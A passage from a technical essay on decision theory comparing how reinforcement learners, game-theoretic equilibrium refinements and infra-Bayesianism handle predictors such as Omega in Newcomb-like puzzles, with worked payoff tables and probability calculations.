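After rescaling, random filling has probability 1. The agent concludes that the contents do not depend on its policy, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Later evidence cannot raise the probability of the Omega hypothesis above zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the agent had considered only the Omega hypothesis, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule would both have been zero, and the rule would have given no answer.

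Given what the agent now believes, taking both boxes is sensible. But Omega forecasts this response, which is why a real Omega leaves the box empty. The agent's plan for a full box supports itself. As long as the plan is to take both, a full box would prove that there is no perfect Omega, and if there is no perfect Omega, taking both is right. The agent never has to carry out the plan, so it never learns what it loses by planning this way.

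An agent with policy 1/2 faces the opposite risk. It expects a full box, so if Omega errs once and leaves the box empty, the agent must assign probability zero to Omega being a perfect predictor. It then has no reason to leave the thousand behind if it ever sees the million again. If it switches to policy 2/2, an accurate Omega will leave the box empty from then on, and the prediction that was once wrong will be correct.

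In Kosoy's view, a learning agent that sees something a hypothesis rules out has to discard that hypothesis and act on the ones that remain. An updateless agent would keep its original plan, because it chose its response to a full box while it still believed in Omega. It would then be acting on a hypothesis that its own observations have refuted. A later section discusses whether an agent should be expected to do this, which is disputed.

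### Learning what each action pays

An agent can also learn without hypotheses. A value-based reinforcement learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. It never conditions on an event of probability zero, because it only averages the rewards it has received.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, worked out which policies such learners can converge to when the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. A policy can be random, such as "take one box with probability 0.7", and the predictor knows the probabilities but not how each draw will turn out. Their main theorem assumes that the learner takes the actions with the highest estimates more and more reliably, and that if its policy converges, its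 estimates approach the true values under that policy. If the learner does converge to a policy, that policy is "ratifiable" in every situation the learner meets infinitely often, meaning that each action the policy ever takes there is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy.

The argument for the theorem is by contradiction. If the learner settled on a policy under which another action yielded more reward, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would start taking that action, so it would not have settled.

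Their version of the original Newcomb's problem shows what this costs. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. With probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box, and one-boxing then pays 10 and two-boxing 15. Otherwise, one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing 5. Under any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more on average, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. The average payoff of the policy as a whole is

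p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy earns 10, and the only one that the learner can settle on earns 5.

The learner draws the wrong conclusion from its experiments. While it mostly takes one box, the opaque box is usually full, so when it tries taking both, it usually gets 15 and raises its estimate of two-boxing. It then takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher. Bell and colleagues describe the same mistake with self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and the careful days would probably look better. Once everyone knows these cars are always careful, people cut in front of them, and the careful policy does worse than the experiment suggested.

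In the full-box form of the transparent puzzle, the theorem leads to policy 2/2. If the learner settled on taking only the large box with some positive probability when it is full, it would keep seeing full boxes, and each time taking both would pay $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000. Its policy would not be ratifiable when the box is full, so it cannot have settled on it. For example, suppose the learner always takes both boxes when the large one is empty, and when it is full takes only the large one 1% of the time, as an experiment. Omega fills the box in 1% of rounds, so in 10,000 rounds the learner sees about 100 full boxes. It takes both in about 99 of them and confirms that this pays $1,000 more. Its table of estimates does not show that there were full boxes only because of its 1% chance of taking one box.

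In this setting, the outcome of an action is defined even if the policy gives that action probability zero, so the 0/0 does not arise. The 0/0 does arise if Omega can also foresee each random draw. The learner then never takes both boxes when the box is full, so it has no payoffs to average for that choice, and its estimate stays at the value the programmer initially set. If that value was $0, the learner soon finds that one-boxing pays a million, adopts it, and sees a full box nearly every round. If it was $2,000,000, the learner keeps planning to take both, finds the box empty except when it randomly draws one-boxing as an experiment, and never corrects the estimate.

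The opaque-box version, in which the predictor forecasts the action itself, is easier to learn from. Two-boxing tends to pay about a thousand dollars and one-boxing about a million, so the learner one-boxes. Bell and colleagues note that this version reduces to an ordinary learning problem, and Kosoy says classical reinforcement learning can handle the original Newcomb's problem.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. If the outcomes change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by a fair coin toss. A learner that picks the action it currently estimates to be best, apart from rare experiments, never mixes evenly, so it keeps switching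 which city it prefers. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even learners that mix their actions more smoothly almost surely fail to settle.

A weaker theorem applies to learners that stop experimenting. If the estimates need to be right only for actions the learner takes infinitely often, the actions in its final policy must all yield the same reward, but a neglected action may yield more. Any policy without randomness meets this condition, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A learner can therefore settle permanently on one-boxing because it stopped trying two-boxing too early.

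### Trial and error over whole policies

The agent does better if it estimates the value of policies instead of actions. The transparent puzzle has four policies, so the agent keeps four estimates. Before each round, it picks a policy and follows it whatever it sees, and afterwards it credits the payoff to that policy. If Omega forecasts the policy that the agent has just picked, four rounds, one per policy, are enough for the agent to learn what each policy earns. The agent doesn't need to know why the box was full in some rounds and empty in others, or what would have happened if it had taken both boxes after seeing a full one.

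Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs is known as a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A standard algorithm for it is Exp3, which works even if the payoffs change over time. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. Before each round, draw a policy at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small share of the probability spread evenly over all policies.
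3. After the round, divide the payoff by the probability of drawing that policy, so that a policy the agent rarely draws gets proportionally more credit when it does.
4. Raise the weight of the drawn policy exponentially in this adjusted payoff, and repeat.

With K policies, T rounds and suitable settings, the algorithm's expected shortfall against the best single policy is at most about 2.63 × √(T × K × ln K) times the largest possible payoff in one round. For the four policies and 10,000 rounds, this is roughly $620 million out of a possible $10 billion, or 6%. The bound holds even if the agent has no correct hypothesis about Omega.

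It does matter that Omega responds to each change of policy. If Omega fills today's box according to yesterday's policy, the agent credits each payoff to the wrong policy. Whatever is in the box today, a policy that takes both boxes when it sees a full one does at least as well as a policy that doesn't, so the weights drift towards 2/2 and the boxes go empty. The agent could get around the delay by keeping each policy for a hundred days and crediting it with the total, but it would learn a hundred times more slowly, and it would first need to suspect a delay. If Omega made its forecast long ago and never revises it, no change of policy will fill the box.

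The number of policies is a larger problem. An agent with two actions and n possible observations has 2ⁿ policies. With twenty observations there are 1,048,576, and by the formula above, Exp3 would need about 26 billion rounds before its guarantee reached the same 6%. Exp3 treats every policy as a separate slot machine, so even when two policies differ on only one of the twenty observations, it learns nothing about one from a thousand rounds with the other. An agent with a model of the world could work out most of these payoffs without trying the policies at all. Kosoy dismisses the use of Exp3 here as blind trial and error that misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world.

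Other work on learning in Newcomb-like problems has also assigned values directly to policies. According to Bell and colleagues, the agent in such work usually converges to the best policy among those it considers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports a related agent that scores a list of candidate policies, each a different probability of one-boxing, in an opaque-box problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two-boxes when it is below that, which is optimal. However, its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

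A learner might avoid trying every policy by learning a single function that predicts a policy's payoff from a description of it. What it learned about one policy would carry over to similar ones. Bell and colleagues think this would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but they leave open how practical it is. For the transparent puzzle, the description would have to include responses the agent never gives. A function given only what policies 1/2 and 2/2 do with an empty box would predict $1,000 for both.

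## How game theory treats moves that are never made

Game theorists encountered a similar problem decades ago. In many games, a player's choice depends on how she expects others to respond to moves she never makes. She never sees those responses, so nothing corrects her if she is wrong.

### A belief that nobody tests

Suppose player 1 is deciding whether to enter a market where player 2 already sells. If she enters, he can share the market with her or fight her for it.

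| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | has no decision to make | $1 | $1 |
| enters | shares | $2 | $2 |
| enters | fights | $0 | $0 |

Player 2 would share, since he prefers $2 to nothing. Player 1 wrongly believes that he would fight, so she stays out. She gets $1 in every round, just as she expected, and never finds out that she could have had $2.

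Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen after moves that are never made. Staying out meets both conditions. It is player 1's best response to her belief that player 2 would fight, and she is right that she will get $1. Player 2's plan to share is also a best response, since he never has to act on it. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Pierpaolo Battigalli independently introduced the idea in 1987 under the name "conjectural equilibrium". The paper adds that the less the players observe after each round, the more such equilibria there are.

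A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, requires each strategy to be a best response to what the other players would actually do. Staying out is not a best response to a player who would share. But in another equilibrium, which is Nash, player 1 stays out because player 2 plans to fight. Planning to fight does not lower his payoff as long as she believes he will and stays out. An observer who saw only the moves and the money could not distinguish this equilibrium from the one in which she stays out although he would share.

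With two players, there is always a Nash equilibrium that leads to the same moves, provided that each player acts on a single set of beliefs and is right about any chance events. With three players, there may be none. In an example from Bonanno, players 1 and 2 each get $1 if neither of them deviates. If either does, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them it was. Player 1 gets $3 for deviating if player 3 goes right, and player 2 gets $3 for deviating if player 3 goes left. Otherwise the deviator gets nothing. If player 1 expects player 3 to go left and player 2 expects player 3 to go right, neither deviates, and neither learns that one of them is wrong. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because player 3 would have to go left at least two-thirds of the time to deter player 1 and at most one-third of the time to deter player 2.

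False beliefs of this sort can substantially lower an agent's payoff. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call them "superstitions" and describe a government that keeps inflation high because it thinks low inflation would cause high unemployment. It gets a payoff of 1, but low inflation would have given it 3. A government that makes the opposite mistake, thinking that a bad policy is good, tends to correct it because it tries the policy and sees the results.

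Fudenberg and Levine also find signs of the problem in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Responders who reject a low offer know how much they are giving up, but proposers who offer more than they need to do not know this about their own losses, which are three to five times as large.

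### Trembling hands

Game theorists have looked for a principled way to rule out plans like player 2's plan to fight. In 1965, Reinhard Selten gave his first answer, which required each player's plan to be sensible in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own, even a part that play never reaches. The part that begins when player 1 enters contains only player 2's decision. Player 2 does better there by sharing, so Selten's requirement rules out the plan to fight.

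In 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten proposed a stricter test, because the earlier one left some unreached parts of games unexamined. The new test supposes that players' hands tremble, so that they make each available move with at least some small probability ε, whatever they intend. If ε is 1%, the market game works out as follows:

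1. Player 1 enters at least 1% of the time, even if she means to stay out.
2. If player 2 means to share, he averages 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × $2 = $1.0098. If he means to fight, he shares only by accident and averages 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × 0.01 × $2 = $0.9902. So he means to share.
3. Entering is now worth 0.99 × $2 = $1.98 to player 1, and staying out is worth $1. So she means to enter.

The same reasoning works for any ε below ½. As ε goes to zero, the players' behaviour approaches "always enter, always share", which Selten calls a perfect equilibrium. The plan to fight loses money for every positive ε, but not when ε is exactly zero.

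### Beliefs about how a surprise came about

Player 2 sometimes has to act without knowing exactly what player 1 did. Suppose she can enter well stocked or poorly stocked, and he can't tell which. Sharing still gives each of them $2, and fighting still leaves her with nothing. Fighting gives him nothing if she is well stocked, but $3 if she is poorly stocked, because he can then drive her out quickly.

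Let q be the probability he gives to her being well stocked after seeing her enter. Fighting is worth 3 × (1 − q) dollars to him, so he shares if q is above ⅓ and fights if it is below. But if she is certain to stay out, Bayes' rule gives q = 0/0, which is undefined. Selten's 1965 test doesn't help, because player 2's decision no longer begins a game of its own.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require players to have beliefs at every point where they might have to decide, and to decide optimally from there on given those beliefs. At points that play does not reach, the beliefs have to come from trembles. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, explain that this means taking strategies that give every move positive probability, computing beliefs from them by Bayes' rule, and taking the limit of these beliefs as the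 strategies approach the equilibrium.

In the market game, the limit depends on how the trembles shrink.

| Chance she enters well stocked | Chance she enters poorly stocked | q by Bayes' rule | q as ε goes to zero | Player 2's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | ε/(ε + ε) | ½ | shares ($2 against $1.50) |
| ε | 3ε | ε/(ε + 3ε) | ¼ | fights ($2.25 against $2) |
| ε | ε² | ε/(ε + ε²) | 1 | shares ($2 against $0) |
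| ε² | ε | ε²/(ε² + ε) | 0 | fights ($3 against $2) |

Trembles therefore replace 0/0 with a number, but they don't determine which number. If the analyst assumes that player 1 is three times as likely to enter by mistake poorly stocked as well stocked, player 2 fights and she is right to stay out. In another sequential equilibrium, she enters well stocked and he shares.

A perfect equilibrium must be the limit of strategies that are optimal while trembles still occur, whereas the strategies in a sequential equilibrium need to be optimal only once the trembles have vanished. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) notes that this makes Selten's perfect equilibrium the stricter concept, although the two agree in almost all games.

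Economists still use the method. In the market model of *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), some equilibria depend on buyers believing that any price sellers don't normally ask is a sign of low quality, and vanishing trembles justify that belief. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) objects that such beliefs may be largely arbitrary. Equilibria are usually defended as self-enforcing conventions, but a belief about a situation that never arises can't be a convention or enforce anything. The paper proposes ruling out actions in unreached situations if only particular, arbitrary beliefs can justify them. Player 2's plan to fight would fail that test, because it requires q to be below ⅓.

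Probability theory has the same difficulty outside games. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) points out that different sequences of events can shrink to the same event of probability zero and give different conditional probabilities in the limit. Suppose someone picks a random point on a globe and it turns out to lie on a certain circle through both poles. Treating the circle as a very thin band of constant width makes the point equally likely to be anywhere along it. The point is more likely to be near the equator if the circle is treated as very thin wedges between lines of longitude, because the wedges narrow towards the poles.

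### Defining the probabilities directly

Other approaches define probabilities given an impossible event without taking a limit. The oldest treats conditional probability as the basic notion. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1930s, and Alfréd Rényi supplied most of the usual axioms in 1955. P(A | B) is then a number in its own right instead of a ratio, so it can exist even if B has probability zero. For each B on which one can condition, P(· | B) must be an ordinary probability distribution that gives B probability 1. In addition, if A is part of B and B is part of C, then

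P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

In the market game, let A be "she enters well stocked", B be "she enters", and C be everything that might happen. If she is certain to stay out, the equation becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true whatever P(A | B) is. The axioms allow player 2 to have a belief about how she entered, but they don't determine that belief.

A lexicographic probability system uses a list of probability distributions instead of one. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) illustrates it with a die that almost always lands on a face, is infinitely less likely to land on an edge, and is infinitely less likely again to land on a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces ⅙, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners ⅛. To compare two bets, one computes their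 expected values under the first distribution and uses the later ones only to break ties. A bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge is therefore better than one that pays $1 on face 1, but worse than one that pays $1.01 on face 1.

To condition on an event, we discard every distribution in the list that gives it probability zero and condition the rest in the usual way. For example, player 2's first distribution might give probability 1 to player 1 staying out, and his second might give probability ¼ to her entering well stocked and ¾ to her entering poorly stocked. If she enters, he discards the first, and the second gives q = ¼. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, a sequel, uses such lists to characterise Selten's perfect equilibria.

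We can also write the same beliefs with an infinitesimal ι, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Player 2 can give probability 1 − ι to her staying out, ι/4 to her entering well stocked and 3ι/4 to her entering poorly stocked. Bayes' rule then works as usual and gives q = (ι/4)/ι = ¼.

*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) works out how the three approaches relate. If there are finitely many possibilities, lists and infinitesimals are equivalent, in that for every list there is an infinitesimal probability that ranks all bets the same way, and vice versa. Popper's conditional probabilities correspond exactly to lists in which each later distribution is concentrated on possibilities that all the earlier ones gave probability zero. Other lists can express preferences that no Popper function captures. For example,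 the first distribution might give two outcomes probability ½ each, and the second might give all its weight to one of them. That outcome is then very slightly more likely, enough to break a tie but not to outweigh any difference in prize.

With infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimals can express more than lists can. Suppose every whole number is equally likely to be picked. With infinitesimals, each number can have the same probability ι, so a bet on three numbers is better than a bet on two. A list of distributions can't reproduce this, because the first distribution to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number the same probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1.

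The choice between lists and infinitesimals makes no difference in a single round of the transparent puzzle, because the round has only finitely many outcomes. Either one replaces the evidential agent's 0/0 with a defined value. The agent still plans to take both boxes if it sees a full box, so it ends up with $1,000, as it does when Omega has a small ordinary chance of error.

Infinitesimals also don't help a hypothesis when a rival gives the same observation an ordinary positive probability. The 2/2 agent in the previous section gave 99.9% to a perfect Omega and 0.1% to someone who fills the box at random once in a million rounds. Suppose it now allows Omega an infinitesimal chance, ι, of filling the box by mistake. When it sees the million, it compares 0.999 × ι with 0.000000001. The second number is infinitely larger, so the agent still concludes that Omega wasn't involved. A later section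 describes a related device in infra-Bayesianism, written 0+.

### Trembles in reasoning and real experiments

Selten's argument doesn't require any player to actually make a mistake. The analyst imagines the mistakes, works out how the players would respond, and then lets the probability of the mistakes go to zero. Player 1 could do the same reasoning herself, but it would lead her to enter only if she knew that player 2 prefers sharing to fighting. If she thought that fighting would give him $3, she would stay out, however small she made ε.

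Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use what they know about one another's payoffs to form beliefs about moves they haven't seen. Even without trembles, a player 1 who knows that player 2 gets $2 from sharing and nothing from fighting can't go on believing that he would fight.

An experiment requires much less knowledge. If player 1 enters in 1% of rounds, over a thousand rounds she will see player 2 share about ten times, whatever she believed beforehand. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) notes that if nobody experiments, wrong beliefs about play in unreached parts of the game can persist, and so can equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.

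Whether the experiment is worth its cost depends on how patient she is. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to player 2 being someone who always shares, and 90% to his being someone who always fights. If she enters once, she learns which he is, and can stay out afterwards if he fights. Let δ be the value to her now of a dollar in the next round. Entering beats staying out for good if

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × δ > 1

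which holds if δ is above about 0.89. If she gave sharing only a 1% chance, δ would have to be above about 0.99. If she were certain that he would fight, she would never enter.

Fudenberg and Levine simulated a similar choice between a familiar option and a new one that is better than the agent expects. They measured the share of time the agent spent on the new option, giving early rounds more weight. With δ = 0.5, the agent never tried it. With δ = 0.9, the share was 51% for a mildly pessimistic agent whose new option was only somewhat better, and 97% when the new option was much better. A more pessimistic agent still spent no time on it at δ = 0.9. Even very patient players may keep false beliefs about what would happen two or more moves away from normal play, because those situations come up so rarely that there is little to gain from exploring them.

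*Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) interprets trembles as deliberate experiments by players who are unsure how others behave, and uses that interpretation to restrict which players should tremble more towards which moves. This makes the choice of trembles less arbitrary, but only for players who have some reason to experiment.

### When the mistaken player is the predictor

The transparent puzzle resembles the market game, with Omega as player 1. Omega "enters" by filling the large box. The agent then either leaves the thousand behind, which corresponds to sharing, or takes both boxes.

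Suppose Omega is an ordinary player who wants to fill the box only for agents that would leave the $1,000. If it forecasts 2/2 for a 1/2 agent, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, because Omega is right about what the agent does with an empty box, and the agent's plan for a full box doesn't reduce its payoff. The other harmful error that goes unrefuted is mistaking a 1/1 agent for a 2/1 agent. This doesn't produce an equilibrium, because the agent could get $1,000 by taking both boxes.

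The outcome in which the agent gets the million isn't an equilibrium either. Equilibrium concepts hold the other player's strategy fixed, and once Omega has filled the box, the agent gains $1,000 by taking both. Trembles make things worse for the 1/2 agent. If Omega fills the box by mistake in 1% of rounds, regardless of the agent's policy, a plan to leave the thousand behind costs an average of $10 a round (0.01 × $1,000). Trembles eliminated the plan to fight that was keeping player 1 out of the market game, but here they eliminate the plan that a perfect predictor would reward, because the imagined mistakes don't depend on the agent's policy. Reasoning from payoffs also eliminates that plan. An Omega that knew only that the agent likes money would expect it to take both boxes, even if the agent would actually take one.

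In the transparent puzzle, a real experiment could expose the false forecast, but only Omega can run it, by filling the box for an agent it expects to take both boxes. In the market game, player 1 holds the false belief, and she can test it by entering, at the risk of a dollar. In the puzzle, Omega holds the false belief and the agent bears the loss, like player 2, who loses a dollar every round that player 1 stays out and has no move that would make her enter.

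## Representing a predictor by a set of possible environments

Infra-Bayesianism represents Omega with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made, and evaluates a policy by its lowest expected reward across these environments.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. Kosoy argued on AXRP that no such hypothesis can fully describe a world that contains a predictor of the agent, such as Omega. An agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each one must be easier to compute than the agent itself. Omega can work out everything the agent will do, so an exact description of Omega is too complex to be one of them. There would also be a paradox if the agent could work out what Omega had predicted, because it could then do the opposite.

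In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of distributions. In the simplest case, the agent might believe only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.45. Kosoy also gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis contains every distribution that fits this pattern, so the remaining bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. The agent does not average over the set, because the average would be a single distribution and would again give definite odds for bits the agent knows nothing about.

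A bet then has a range of expected values, and the agent goes by the lowest. With the coin above, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.30 and one that pays $1 on tails is worth $0.55. For policies π and a set E of environments e, the rule is

best policy = argmax over π of ( min over e in E of E[U | π, e] )

Kosoy and Diffractor call whatever picks the minimum "Murphy". The name is shorthand for the "min" in the formula, and the agent need not believe it has an enemy.

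The agent's pessimism is limited in two ways. First, Murphy chooses a distribution but not the outcome drawn from it, so he can't make a fair coin land badly. Second, the agent gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses, and Murphy chooses separately within each. Suppose the agent gives 5% to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does. Within that hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor. This lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses that make up the other 95%.

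### Nirvana and the opaque box

If we fix the policy argument π of a policy-dependent environment ν(π, h), we get an ordinary environment in which Omega has already predicted that policy. The original Newcomb's problem has two policies, so it gives two environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box.

With only these two environments, the agent wrongly takes both boxes. Whichever choice it makes, Murphy picks the environment where Omega forecast two-boxing, so the agent gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both.

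To prevent this, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* adds a special observation called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward and ends the history. The agent receives it whenever its action differs from the prediction built into its environment.

| Policy | Omega forecast one box | Omega forecast both boxes | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0, replaced by Nirvana | $0 | $1,000,000 |
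| takes both | $1,001,000, replaced by Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment in which it would reach Nirvana. This leaves only the correct forecast for each policy. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. It never expects to reach Nirvana, which serves only to deter Murphy from choosing false forecasts.

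For this to work, the agent must gain more from Nirvana than it loses through the false forecast. In counterfactual mugging, suppose Nirvana is worth N dollars and Omega wrongly forecasts that a willing payer will refuse. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it pays, contradicts the forecast and gets N, for an average of N/2. With an accurate forecast, it would average $4,950. Murphy chooses the accurate forecast only if N is above $9,900, so a Nirvana equal to the top prize of $10,000 is barely enough. If the coin landed tails only once in a thousand tosses, N would have to be nearly $10 million. An infinite N is always enough, as long as the agent has some chance of contradicting the forecast.

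A drawback of infinite rewards is that policies must be deterministic. An agent that randomized internally, choosing one box or two with equal probability, would have a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so it would consider its policy optimal. Diffractor instead treats any source of randomness as part of the environment. The agent can consult a random-number generator, but the generator may be biased, or Omega may be able to read it.

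### Murphy's choice in the transparent puzzle

The full-box form of the transparent puzzle has four policies and so four environments. Outcomes here are measured in losses instead of dollars, with a loss of 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, so Murphy picks the forecast with the largest loss.

| Policy | Forecast 1/1 (box full) | Forecast 1/2 (box full) | Forecast 2/1 (box empty) | Forecast 2/2 (box empty) | Worst case | Loss with a perfect Omega |
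|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nirvana | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Nirvana | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2/1 | Nirvana | Nirvana | 1 | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |
| 2/2 | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

For an agent with policy 1/2, Murphy picks the forecast 2/2, which is the unrefuted misprediction described earlier. The agent never does anything that would send it to Nirvana, so Murphy isn't penalized for the false forecast. Making Nirvana more valuable wouldn't help, because the agent has no chance of reaching it.

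Policies 1/2 and 2/2 therefore tie at 0.999. They differ only in what the agent does when the box is full, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing or two-boxing in that case, even though against a real Omega 1/2 earns a million dollars and 2/2 earns a thousand. When the box is empty, the agent does prefer two-boxing. It ranks 1/1 below 1/2 because Murphy can respond to 1/1 with the forecast 2/1, which leaves the agent with nothing.

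Almost anything else the agent believes could break the tie, and could easily break it the wrong way. Suppose the agent gives 0.1% to a second hypothesis, in which someone fills the large box at random, regardless of policy. Under that hypothesis, taking both boxes when the large one is full earns an extra $1,000. Both policies guarantee $1,000 under the main hypothesis, so the second hypothesis breaks the tie and the agent chooses 2/2.

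Repeating the puzzle doesn't help either. Murphy can choose a new forecast every round, and against policy 1/2 he can choose 2/2 every time. An agent that takes this hypothesis seriously comes to expect an empty box, whatever it plans to do with a full one. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's regret is the gap between its worst-case value and the worst-case value of the best policy. By this measure, an agent with policy 2/2 has no regret, even though it gets $999,000 less per round than a perfect Omega would have given a 1/2 agent.

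In the empty-box form, the same method finds the best policy, which is 2/1. Murphy must give a 2/1 agent $1,001,000, because the agent refutes every wrong forecast. Under Murphy's best replies, 1/1 gets $1,000,000 and the other two policies get $1,000.

One could also reverse the method, so that the agent assumes the best case and a contradicted forecast leads to infinite punishment. Kosoy agrees that this gives the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. In the full-box form it would even do better, because an optimistic agent with policy 1/2 assumes that Omega has forecast it correctly and expects the million. But in the empty-box form, an optimistic agent with policy 2/2 would expect $1,001,000, because Omega might mistake it for a 2/1 agent and none of its actions would reveal the error. It would therefore rate 2/2 as highly as 2/1, although a real Omega would give it only $1,000. Kosoy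 assumes the worst because the agent is then guaranteed to do at least as well as it expected if the true environment is in the set, and assuming the best provides no comparable guarantee.

### Deleting probability instead of paying a reward

Later versions of the theory do without Nirvana. Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the objects they use, which are called contributions. A contribution θ gives each outcome x a number between 0 and 1, like a probability distribution, but its total may be less than 1:

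Σ θ(x) ≤ 1

The missing amount is the probability that the agent acts against the forecast. The theory removes the probability of any such history and does not reassign it.

A supracontribution is a set of contributions that is closed and convex, contains the contribution that is zero everywhere, and contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The expected loss is the largest that any member gives:

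E[L] = max over θ in the set of Σ θ(x) L(x)

A history with zero probability adds nothing to the sum, just like a history in which the agent suffers no loss. Since losses are never negative, this is the best possible result for the agent. Murphy wants a large sum, and he can't use the probability that a contradiction deletes to increase it.

XOR blackmail illustrates the arithmetic. The chance of termites is still 1%. If $1,000,000 of termite damage counts as a loss of 1, then paying the blackmailer $1,000 is a loss of 0.001.

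| Agent | Forecast | What happens | Total probability left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would pay | pays | 99%: letter, agent pays; 1%: termites, no letter | 1 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| would pay | refuses | 99%: no letter, no termites; 1%: letter, contradiction | 0.99 | 0 |
| would refuse | refuses | 99%: no letter, no termites; 1%: termites and letter | 1 | 0.01 |
| would refuse | pays | 99%: letter, contradiction; 1%: termites, no letter | 0.01 | 0.01 |

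Murphy can impose a loss of 0.01099 on an agent that would pay and 0.01 on one that would refuse, so the agent refuses, which is the better policy.

It matters that we don't scale the remaining probability back up to 1. In the last row, only the history with termites is left. If we rescaled its probability from 0.01 to 1, the expected loss would be 1, and Murphy would choose that forecast for any agent that refused. The agent would then pay the blackmailer to avoid a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening.

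To apply this to repeated puzzles, the theory uses a supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent acting in a world whose state it can't fully see. In a supra-POMDP, each step leads to a supracontribution instead of a single distribution. For a puzzle with a predictor, the hidden state consists of Omega's forecast and what the agent has observed so far in the round. A round goes as follows:

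1. The forecast starts out completely open, and Murphy may choose any policy.
2. As long as the agent acts as forecast, the rules of the puzzle determine the probabilities of the next observation.
3. If the agent acts against the forecast, the next step is ⊥, the set whose only member is the contribution that is zero everywhere. The history stops there.
4. At the end of the round, the forecast is open again.

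Replacing Nirvana with ⊥ makes the mathematics tidier but doesn't solve the transparent puzzle. In the opaque puzzle, an agent that takes both boxes when the forecast is one-boxing goes to ⊥ with certainty, so its expected loss is 0. Murphy does better with the correct forecast, under which the agent gets only the $1,000. In the transparent puzzle, an agent with policy 1/2 under the forecast 2/2 never reaches ⊥, so its loss is still 0.999.

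Diffractor once regarded Nirvana as a "weird hack that happens to work", but later found that it follows from the mathematics. In the infinite version, where rewards have no upper limit, ⊥ corresponds to an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention. In the finite version, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, ⊥ is worth exactly 1. The loss scale above corresponds to the finite version, so the loss in the environment Murphy chooses may be only slightly higher than in the alternative. In counterfactual mugging on a similar scale, for example, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.5 under the correct forecast and 0.495 under the false one.

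### Conditioning on one's own choice

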